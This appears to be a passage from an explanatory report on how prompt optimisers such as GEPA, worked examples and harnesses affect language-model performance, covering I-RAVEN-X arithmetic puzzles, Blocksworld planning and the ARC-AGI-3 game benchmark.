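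Akinwande and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, which match a picture with a written description of each class. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, handwritten prompts had an error rate of 24.3% on training images and 25.6% on test images. A version of the bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 31.9%. The researchers also randomly changed some of the training labels and searched for prompts that fit them. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, which suggests that the prompts couldn't memorise the wrong labels.

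The same search did overfit when it had little data. Using 20 images per class from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it found prompts with an error rate of 2.0% on those images and 13.8% on the test set. On a similar set with 100 classes, the rates were 15.6% and 36.7%. Both gaps are larger than the selection effect in the ten-prompt example, probably because the search chose from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Akinwande and colleagues' defence of prompt engineering therefore applies best to large datasets, but people often tune prompts on small ones.

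Madras and colleagues found some support for preferring plausible prompts when data is scarce. A search for accuracy alone produced the 30-word question, which had an error rate of 8.7% in training but 14.1% on the test set. A search that minimised the bound produced "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on the test set. These results come from a single dataset, so the shorter prompt's advantage could be due to chance.

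The bound also assumes that new problems come from the same source as the old ones, so a small gap on I-RAVEN would not guarantee a small gap on matrices with longer rows.

### An automatic prompt optimiser

Software can now do the trying and choosing. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely used method that has a language model rewrite prompts after reading about their failures. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto, and the method works as follows:

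1. Divide the available examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and start a pool with one simple prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool at random, favouring those with the top score on many individual validation examples.
3. Run it on a few examples from the feedback set, and record the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
4. Give this record to a language model, which proposes a revised prompt.
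5. Run the revision on the same few examples. If it does better, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

Step 2 keeps prompts even if they do well on only some problems. In a comparison on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule raised average accuracy by 12.4 points, while always revising the current highest-scoring prompt raised it by 6.1.

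For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the starting prompt only named the input and output fields. GEPA turned it into a page of advice on writing a second search query, such as looking for what the first search had missed and not paraphrasing the question. This structure came from a model analyzing its own errors, although people wrote the feedback and divided the task into two searches.

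Agrawal and colleagues measured the results on separate test sets. The table gives GPT-4.1 mini's scores with prompts that GEPA optimised for that model and with prompts it optimised for Qwen3 8B.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Optimised for GPT-4.1 mini | Optimised for Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
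| PUPA (protecting private data) | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |
| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 | 62.0 |

The average gain of 12.2 points was measured on problems that GEPA had not used, so the winner's curse can't explain it. Optimisation can still make a prompt worse. A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's test score on IFBench from 36.9 to 28.2. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had only 30 training examples, and accuracy on 50 test questions was 34.0% with its prompts but 62.4% with the original prompt.

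The validation score doesn't reliably reveal such failures if the validation set is small. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with a small 2026 Qwen model and only 16 validation problems, then tested the resulting prompts on 600 other problems.

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on the 16 validation problems | Gain on 600 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions, simple prompt | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
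| Classifying bank customers' messages, simple prompt | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K word problems, simple prompt | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Classifying questions, already optimised prompt | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Classifying bank customers' messages, already optimised prompt | 25.0 points | 4.1 points |

With 256 validation problems and simple starting prompts, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set didn't lead GEPA to better prompts. In longer runs on question classification, the held-out gain was 18.5 points with 16 validation problems and 19.0 with 256. Scoring each prompt on fewer problems left enough budget to build a pool of 91 prompts instead of nine, which may have made up for the noisier choices. For GEPA, a small validation set mainly distorted the reported gain. The larger set did help MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses from a fixed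 set of instructions, raising its held-out gain on the same task from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

Other tests from 2026 also showed that gains often persist on new data, though they shrink. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts raised validation accuracy by an average of 7.9 points and test accuracy by 5.2. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used a stricter test, with 500 tasks that shared no topic with the tuning data. The average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 validation tasks. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight models with 559 held-out chess puzzles. Accuracy rose for some combinations of optimiser and model but stayed the same or fell for others.

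### Optimised prompts on other models

The prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 mini's scores about three quarters as much as prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself. About half of the gain from the Qwen3 8B prompts came from HotpotQA, and they added only 3.3 and 1.1 points on the two mathematics benchmarks.

Later studies found less reliable transfer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested transfer on difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for sorting the messages of a group chat into separate conversations. Two kinds of prompt optimised for a Qwen model improved its results, but on Google's Gemma 4, one kind did at least as well as the original prompt and the other usually did worse.

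The difference may depend on what the optimiser adds to the prompt. Advice to search for the missing fact describes the task, so it can help any model that doesn't already do so. A correction for one model's tendencies may be useless or harmful for a model with different ones, as the prefix that helped GPT-4 was for Llama-3.

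## Whether the gains carry over to longer and larger problems

A technique can also stop working when the problems grow, even if the model stays the same. To test this, Hersche and colleagues built I-RAVEN-X, which has the same attributes and rules as I-RAVEN but longer rows and larger numbers. They still prompted the model separately for each attribute and took a vote over seven answers. Each attribute still follows its own rule, so the prompts' structure fits these puzzles as well as it fits the originals.

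### How I-RAVEN-X makes the puzzles larger

The program that generates I-RAVEN-X has settings for the number of columns and the number of values an attribute can take. Hersche and colleagues used ten columns throughout, with 50, 100 or 1,000 possible values per attribute, starting from 0. I-RAVEN has three columns and only five to ten values per attribute. The program picks a rule for each attribute at random, again leaving out arithmetic for shape, and fills in the rows.

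| Rule | How the program fills a row of ten |
|---|---|
| Constant | It draws one number and repeats it |
| Progression | It picks a step of −2, −1, 1 or 2 and a starting number that keeps the row within the range |
| Arithmetic, addition | It draws nine numbers, limiting each draw so that the total stays within the range, and puts their sum in tenth place |
| Arithmetic, subtraction | It draws the last nine numbers and puts their sum in first place, so the first number minus the next eight gives the tenth |
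| Distribute ten | It draws ten different numbers for the top row and shifts them one place for each row below |

Longer rows clearly demand more work only under the arithmetic rule, where the solver has to combine nine numbers instead of two. A row that runs 224, 226, 228 and so on up to 240 leaves little doubt that 242 comes next. Under the distribute rule, the missing number is the one that appears in the other rows but not in the last, so the solver has to search but not calculate.

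One of the sample puzzles uses subtraction. Its middle row is 848, 0, 0, 0, 387, 2, 106, 7, 308, 38, and its last row begins 611, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 551, 0. The missing number is 611 − 2 − 551 = 58, but GPT-4 answered 352. Six of the nine given numbers are zeros, so calculating the answer takes only two subtractions. Identifying the rule is the hard part because it requires checking long calculations in the complete rows.

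### The 2024 results

The last column of this table is an estimate explained below.

| Model | Puzzles | Arithmetic values correct | Puzzles solved | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | I-RAVEN | 73.6% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4 | I-RAVEN-X, 50 values | 30.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4 | I-RAVEN-X, 100 values | 25.1% | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4 | I-RAVEN-X, 1,000 values | 8.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
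| Llama-3 70B | I-RAVEN | 45.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | I-RAVEN-X, 50 values | 1.5% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | I-RAVEN-X, 100 values | 2.6% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | I-RAVEN-X, 1,000 values | 0.4% | 74.2% | 76.7% |

Llama-3 solved three quarters of the puzzles while getting almost no arithmetic right. This was possible partly because, as on I-RAVEN, more than half of the puzzles contain no arithmetic.

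The rest comes from the matching program, which can rescue a wrong prediction. If the eight candidates combine two shapes, two sizes and two colours, as assumed earlier, a wrong colour usually leads to a tie that a random choice gets right half the time. Colour follows the arithmetic rule in a quarter of the puzzles. If $a$ is the model's accuracy on arithmetic and it makes no other mistakes, the final choice has the right colour with probability

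$$\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\left(a + \frac{1-a}{2}\right) = \frac{7+a}{8}$$

The same holds for size, so the expected puzzle accuracy is

$$\left(\frac{7+a}{8}\right)^2$$

This is the estimate in the table. It is slightly higher than all eight scores, by at most 3 points for seven of them and about 4 points for the other. This is probably because it leaves out mistakes under the other rules and wrong values that happen to match a wrong candidate.

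By this formula, a model that got every arithmetic value wrong would still score 76.6%, which is exactly GPT-4's score with 1,000 values. GPT-4 therefore lost nearly everything that arithmetic had contributed to its score, even though the total fell only from 93.2% to 76.6%. The fit also suggests that both models remained close to perfect on the other rules.

The study didn't test entangled prompts or single answers on I-RAVEN-X, so it doesn't show whether splitting the attributes or voting still helps there. GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy fell from 73.6% to 30.4% when rows grew from three panels to ten and the range grew from at most ten values to 50, so either change could have caused the fall. The further fall to 8.4% is due to the larger range alone.

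### Finding the rule and doing the sum

Hersche and colleagues conclude that the models were weak at both recognising and carrying out arithmetic rules. On the small matrices, recognition seems to have been the main problem. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, on all 118 calculations that combine two single-digit numbers into a single-digit result, and every model got all of them right. The calculations in I-RAVEN are about as easy, but Llama-3 got fewer than half of the arithmetic values right, probably because it failed to identify which calculation to do.

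The error analysis mentioned earlier also supports this, since 32 of GPT-4's 68 wrong values on I-RAVEN fit a rule read from an incomplete part of the matrix. Hersche and colleagues compare this with research on verbal analogies, in which children tend to answer by association with the end of the problem, while adults apply the relation from its beginning. The remaining 36 errors fit none of the rules they tried. The answer of 352 in the subtraction puzzle doesn't fit such a rule either, since copying the last number would give 0 and continuing the last step would give −551.

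With rows of ten, the calculation itself could also plausibly cause failures. GPT-4 again had to answer without written steps. A model that answers directly writes the first digit of a sum before the later ones, even though the first digit can depend on a carry from the end. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied this in *The Lookahead Limitation* using three small models, including Llama-3 8B. The models' accuracy fell steeply as the number of three-digit numbers to add rose from two to 11.

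Their explanation is that the models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the first digit is 1 + 2 = 3 plus any carry from the tens. The tens add up to 9, so there is a carry only if the units produce one, which a model looking one digit ahead can't see. It has to guess between 3 and 4. With two numbers, the tens can add up to anything from 0 to 18, and only a total of 9 is ambiguous. If all totals are equally likely, the expected accuracy on the first digit is

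$$\frac{18 + 0.5}{19} \approx 97.4\%$$

With nine numbers, the units can carry as much as 8 into the tens, which makes 64 of the 82 possible totals ambiguous. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{18 + 64 \times 0.5}{82} \approx 61\%$$

Many I-RAVEN-X rows may be easier than this, because zeros add nothing. The calculation also can't account for Llama-3's 1.5% with 50 values, where the sums have at most two digits. That score is so low that the model must usually have missed the rule. GPT-4's fall from 30.4% to 8.4% as the range grew suggests the size of the numbers mattered too. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a solver has to add up the finished rows to discover that the rule is addition.

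Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, arithmetic expressions with 1 to 29 operations on single-digit numbers. It got 24.1% right when it answered directly and 56.1% when told to think step by step. A hint that every intermediate result has a single digit raised the score for direct answers to 45.6%. With that hint, the instruction to think step by step no longer helped, but worked examples raised accuracy to 69.3%. The hint apparently gave the model some of the same help as the written steps.

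Later models are much better at plain addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that they did very well on addition and averages with or without long reasoning, but needed it for multiplication, division and harder operations, often using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that models still had trouble adding two numbers of up to 100 digits when asked for "just the answer". GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers grew, mostly because they misaligned the numbers or made carrying errors. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code made few mistakes. This weakness should matter little in I-RAVEN-X, where numbers have at most three digits. The GPT-4 and Llama-3 scores therefore show how models from 2023 and 2024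 did without written working, and are weak evidence about what later models can do with it.

### ARLC, a system with addition built in

ARLC, the program that outperformed both language models, handles carries easily because its designers built addition into the way it represents numbers. *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system, whose name stands for Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness. It turns every attribute value into a vector of 1,024 zeros and ones, divided into four blocks with a single 1 in each. An operation called *binding* combines two vectors into a third.

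The system starts from a random vector $\mathbf{z}$ and represents the value $v$ by binding $v$ copies of it, written $\mathbf{z}^v$. Binding two such vectors then adds their values:

$$\mathbf{z}^{v_1} \otimes \mathbf{z}^{v_2} = \mathbf{z}^{v_1 + v_2}$$

Binding adds the positions of the ones in each block, wrapping around at the end of the block. If $\mathbf{z}$ has its 1 at position 3, the value 2 has its 1 at position 6 and the value 5 has its 1 at position 15. Binding these two values puts the 1 at position 21, which represents 7. The reverse operation, unbinding, subtracts the positions.

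ARLC's rules all share one template. In ordinary numbers, it is

$$r = (c_1 + \dots + c_6) - (c_7 + \dots + c_{12})$$

Each of the 12 slots in a rule has eight options: the values of the two known panels in the row, the values of five panels from the other rows, and zero. Training adjusts which option each slot uses. If a row begins with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the addition rule is $x_1 + x_2$ with zeros in the other slots, and a progression is $x_2 + x_2 - x_1$. For distribute three, ARLC adds up a finished row and subtracts $x_1$ and $x_2$. It learns five rules, so it has 5 × 12 × 8 = 480 parameters. To solve a puzzle, ARLC applies every rule to the two finished rows and gives the most weight to those that predict the last panel correctly.

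The designers chose 12 slots after a simpler template with six failed. In one of their examples, the rows are 9, 0, 9 and 6, 3, 9, followed by 3, 2 and a gap. Addition fits both complete rows and gives 5 for the gap. The formula for distribute three also fits them, because each row adds up to 18, and it gives 13. With six slots, the system could not distinguish the two rules. The extra slots let it check whether the first column has the same sum as a row, as it always does under distribute three. The first column in this example also adds up to 18, so the check would not help here. It evidently helps on other problems, because going from six slots to 12 raised accuracy on single figures from 95.2% to 98.4%.

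Hersche and colleagues tested a version that learned its rules and one whose rules they had programmed by hand.

| | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X, 50 values | 100 values | 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, puzzles solved | 98.4% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90.6% |
| Learned, arithmetic | 99.9% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| Programmed, puzzles solved | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Programmed, arithmetic | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

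The programmed version's high scores are unsurprising, since it has the correct rules and an operation that adds any numbers in the range. The learned version is a better test. It trained only on the smallest range, and for the larger ranges the researchers replaced its number vectors without retraining it. Like the language models, it lost substantial accuracy in arithmetic that its puzzle scores don't show, but with a range of 1,000 values it got 61.6% of the arithmetic values right, compared with GPT-4's 8.4%.

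The comparison is less even for longer rows. For rows of ten, the researchers widened ARLC's template to 22 slots and trained its learned version on rows of that length. They made no comparable adjustment for the language models. ARLC's scores therefore show that its rules carry over to larger numbers, but not that a system trained on rows of three can handle rows of ten.

ARLC's designers also supplied by hand the vectors that add, the template, the number of rules and the separation of the attributes. These choices can be inspected, and they limit what the system can learn. For example, it can't represent multiplication or the rule in the invented puzzle that colour is the sum of shape and size.

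### Worked examples and taller stacks

Stechly and colleagues tested more directly whether help in a prompt extends to larger problems. They used Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a solver moves labelled blocks one at a time to form the required stacks. In their especially easy version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The worked examples in their prompts ranged from general explanations of planning to this exact procedure. The table gives the accuracy on 261 problems.

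| What the prompt adds | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify every move | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples that take all stacks apart and rebuild them | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples that stack blocks from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The prompt about taking stacks apart, which applies to every Blocksworld problem, came within 8 points of the most specific prompt for GPT-4 and beat it by more than 12 points for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. These results don't quite support Stechly and colleagues' claim that only the most specific prompt kept anything near the full improvement. The examples helped when they contained a usable procedure for building a stack, even if the procedure was more general than the problem required.

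The evidence on size is stronger. The stacking examples showed how to build stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems had stacks of three to 20. Accuracy dropped steeply as the stacks grew with every prompt tested, although the procedure is the same for 20 blocks as for three. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples and had not learned the procedure.

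The drop varied across other tasks in the same study. In one, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had each flipped it or left it alone. With worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo made no errors for up to four people and stayed above 90% accuracy until there were about 31. In another, it had to join the last letters of a list of words, and its answers for long lists contained the right letters but in the wrong order or number. Accuracy fell much less on long lists with least-to-most prompting, so the way a prompt presents a procedure can affect how well the procedure works on longer problems.

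Voting did not reliably improve accuracy on the stacking problems. The researchers sampled five plans per problem and kept the most frequent one, but in most cases all five were different, so the vote became a random choice. With the stacking examples in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. A random choice among five samples is, on average, as accurate as a single sample, so GPT-4-Turbo's loss may come from the sampling temperature of 0.7.

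*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues instead that such failures occur because chain-of-thought examples are the wrong kind of help for planning. They lead a model along a single line of thought, whereas many planning problems require it to explore several options and backtrack. This is a fair criticism of the method in general, but it doesn't explain the drop as the stack gets taller, because building one stack from blocks on a table never requires backtracking. The paper also reports that models lose track of where the blocks are, which fits the drop better.

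### Reasoning models and longer plans

Models trained to reason at length soon surpassed these results without worked examples. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved 97.8% of them, compared with 34.6% for GPT-4. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 problems with six to 20 blocks. As with the prompts in the previous study, the gain shrank as the problems grew.

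*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a similar limit in the Towers of Hanoi. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take about 100 to 250 moves. The first mistake usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, so the models had not simply run out of room to write. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the experiments also included puzzles with no solution. That is a serious flaw, but it can't explain the Towers of Hanoi failures, because that puzzle has a solution for any number of disks.

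Newer models can solve much larger problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, solved 245 of the 360 tasks without tools. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Each prompt contained a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other kinds of problem. The newer models therefore needed much less similarity between example and problem than GPT-4 did.

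Meaningful names still helped the language models. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced names such as "drive" and "truck" with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved only 152. The change did not affect the conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core and used far less computation.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of reasoning tokens grows with the length of a plan. They gave Gemini 3 Pro one worked example with four blocks, then problems with up to 220 goal blocks or towers up to 1,000 blocks high. On the problems it solved, the model used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, so a 1,000-step plan would take about 47,000. Failures clustered near the longest outputs, which suggests that the amount of written working limited the model.

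In most of these problems, each goal block also stood in its own tower, so the solver could clear the towers one at a time without considering how they affect each other. Gemini 3 Pro found this way of dividing the problem on its own. When each tower held two goal blocks instead, the share of problems it solved stayed at about 58%, but the share it solved with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%. The paper's statement that successful plans stay at the optimum therefore needs qualifying, since most of the model's successful plans were longer than necessary even in the easier version.

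How much a scaffold helps depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a multi-agent planning scaffold on four task sets from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. The scaffold raised average success from 76.6% to 91.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 74.7% to 89.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 also did much better with the scaffold, solving every problem in three of the four sets, but Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems with or without it.

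## Harnesses for interactive tasks: the case of ARC-AGI-3

A Raven's matrix fits into a single prompt, but a game takes many moves, each requiring at least one query. A model retains nothing from one query to the next unless software includes it in the new prompt. This software, which developers call a *harness*, connects the model to an interactive task and controls what information the model receives, including any carried over from earlier queries. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games released in March 2026, is useful for studying harnesses because several groups have run the same models on it with different harnesses.

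### The games and the scoring

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and acts by pressing one of up to five keys, using undo or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

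Finishing a level is not enough for full marks. If $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is roughly the median number among the people who finished the same level, the score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1 for models that do better than people. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. The formula counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason or run code between moves for as long as it likes without losing points.

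ARC Prize published 25 of the games and withheld 110. It uses 55 of the withheld games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%.

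### Why ARC Prize kept hand-built harnesses off the leaderboard

Opus 4.6 got that score with very few instructions and little supporting software. The instructions were that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this playing without a harness, although the software that passed on the reply was itself a simple harness.

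ARC Prize wanted to measure how models deal with problems that nobody had prepared them for, and it saw two ways a more elaborate harness could defeat that purpose. First, someone who knows the public games can build their solutions into the harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Second, a designer can build in general strategies for this type of game. ARC Prize argues that the score would then partly measure the designer's intelligence. Its human testers, by contrast, had no briefing on strategy and no tools.

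A commenter in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, objected that a ban is unnecessary because an overfitted harness would do badly on the hidden games anyway. This is true of stored solutions, which are useless in a new game. But good general strategies for these games should help on the hidden ones too, and the score would not show how much of the strategy came from people. Hidden games therefore protect only against a harness that fits just the public set, much as held-out problems do when researchers choose a prompt by its score.

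### The Duke harness

ARC Prize also had experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen.

One of these harnesses, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its history and extract the parts it needed. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so a plain record of past frames soon fills the prompt. With the harness, the model solved all three original games in about as many actions as people took. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 with and without the harness on two other games.

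| Game | Without the harness | With the Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize takes the 97.1% score as proof that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, so the text format can't explain its failure without the harness. This seems right. ARC Prize also concludes that the performance of engineered harnesses on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen games.

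The two scores are weaker evidence for ARC Prize's conclusion. TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers worked with, so both games were new to them, unless the TR87 variant closely resembled something they had seen. Taken at face value, the scores show that the harness transferred almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another. ARC Prize also states that performance was extremely uneven across the two sets of games, which would support its conclusion better, but it gives no averages. The failure on BP35 may also have had little to do with the harness, since better access to its history can't help a model that never works out what the game is about.

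### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, had scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to what the official harness discarded.

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each visible reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions,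 so a model could lose the level's first frames before finishing it.

OpenAI wrote its own harness with two changes. It kept the private reasoning in the conversation, and it used *compaction*, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, instead of deleting old messages. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth of the output tokens. Each game is worth 4 points, so the gain is like going from zero to full marks on about six games. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

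The fall in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation. The model wrote much less, apparently because it no longer had to repeat its analysis before each move, whereas a model with more room to think would normally write more. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the retained reasoning and how much from compaction.

OpenAI has an interest in the result. A higher score makes its model look better, and OpenAI ends the post by recommending its own interface, which provides both settings, and relying on comparisons that use them. But OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. It didn't pick them from a long list of candidates by their score on these games, so the result is less subject to the selection effects that inflate the score of a tuned prompt.

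The experiment also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 recognized that objects were mirrored but kept changing its guess about what sort of game it was playing, from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to the model's difficulty in compressing what it saw into a theory. But a model that loses all its private reasoning after each move might behave the same way. The harness can't explain everything, though, because in the same analysis Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory and stuck to it.

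### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize then ran a similar comparison on the semi-private games with a stronger model, and published the results in September 2026 as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The *Standard* harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed for it. For GPT-6 Astra, these harnesses are the two settings from OpenAI's experiment. The costs below are in US dollars for a whole run.

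| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,098 | 17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,317 | 18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,705 | 18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,090 | 19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38,166 | 21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49,791 | 23,457 |

The best results with each harness, the usually quoted 62.7% and 99.9%, came from runs at different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 35.9 points and cut the cost by 34%. At high effort, it raised the score by 45.1 points and cut the cost by 54%. The adapter improved the score and reduced the cost at every level, whereas majority voting gains a little accuracy by using many more queries.

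The differences among the adapter runs mean little. Maximum and high effort are 1.3 points apart, which is less than the 1.8 points that one of the 55 games is worth, and ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average.

With the Standard harness, reasoning effort made a large difference to the score, but the lowest score came from low effort rather than none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. A model with private reasoning turned off may do its thinking in the visible reply, which can go into the notes, while a model on low effort does a little private thinking that the harness then deletes. If so, the no-effort result is a limited, unplanned test of OpenAI's explanation.

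The costs also fall as effort rises from medium to maximum, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves and so needs fewer queries. Even the cheapest run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize found 167 combinations of game and effort level, including public games, that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses. On these, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. This comparison excludes games that only the adapter runs solved, so it doesn't measure the saving on difficult cases. With the adapter at maximum effort, the model also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

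Memory was not the only factor. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two features in July and reached 38.3%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 98.6% at the same effort setting. The two models played different games, and ARC Prize has described the public games inconsistently, as materially easier than the private ones in its 2026 paper but harder than the semi-private set in its current testing policy. The choice of games probably can't explain a gap of 60 points, so most of it must come from the newer model.

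### Stored solutions and restored memory

The harness that replays human moves and the Provider Adapter can both score close to 100%. The replay harness contains the answer to every public game and would be useless in a new one. The adapter only carries what the model saw, did or thought earlier into the next prompt, with no built-in information about any game. It adds no knowledge comparable to the fact that shape, size and colour follow separate rules in Raven's matrices. Its only assumption is that earlier thoughts are worth keeping, which is reasonable for almost any long task.

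OpenAI also argues that the settings restore the conditions its models were trained under, because the models keep their reasoning during training too. On this view, the Standard harness hurts performance by discarding reasoning in a way the model wasn't trained to handle. That is plausible, but the results don't establish it, because better memory should help any player in a long game, whatever its training. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same settings on a model trained without retained reasoning, to see whether it gains as much.

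The comparison with people also supports using the adapter. The action counts that define a perfect score come from human testers who remembered their plans from one move to the next. A person who had to rely on written notes after every move would presumably need more actions.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, makes a similar distinction. According to the technology site Noqta, he rules out harnesses made specifically for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the settings and costs are reported.

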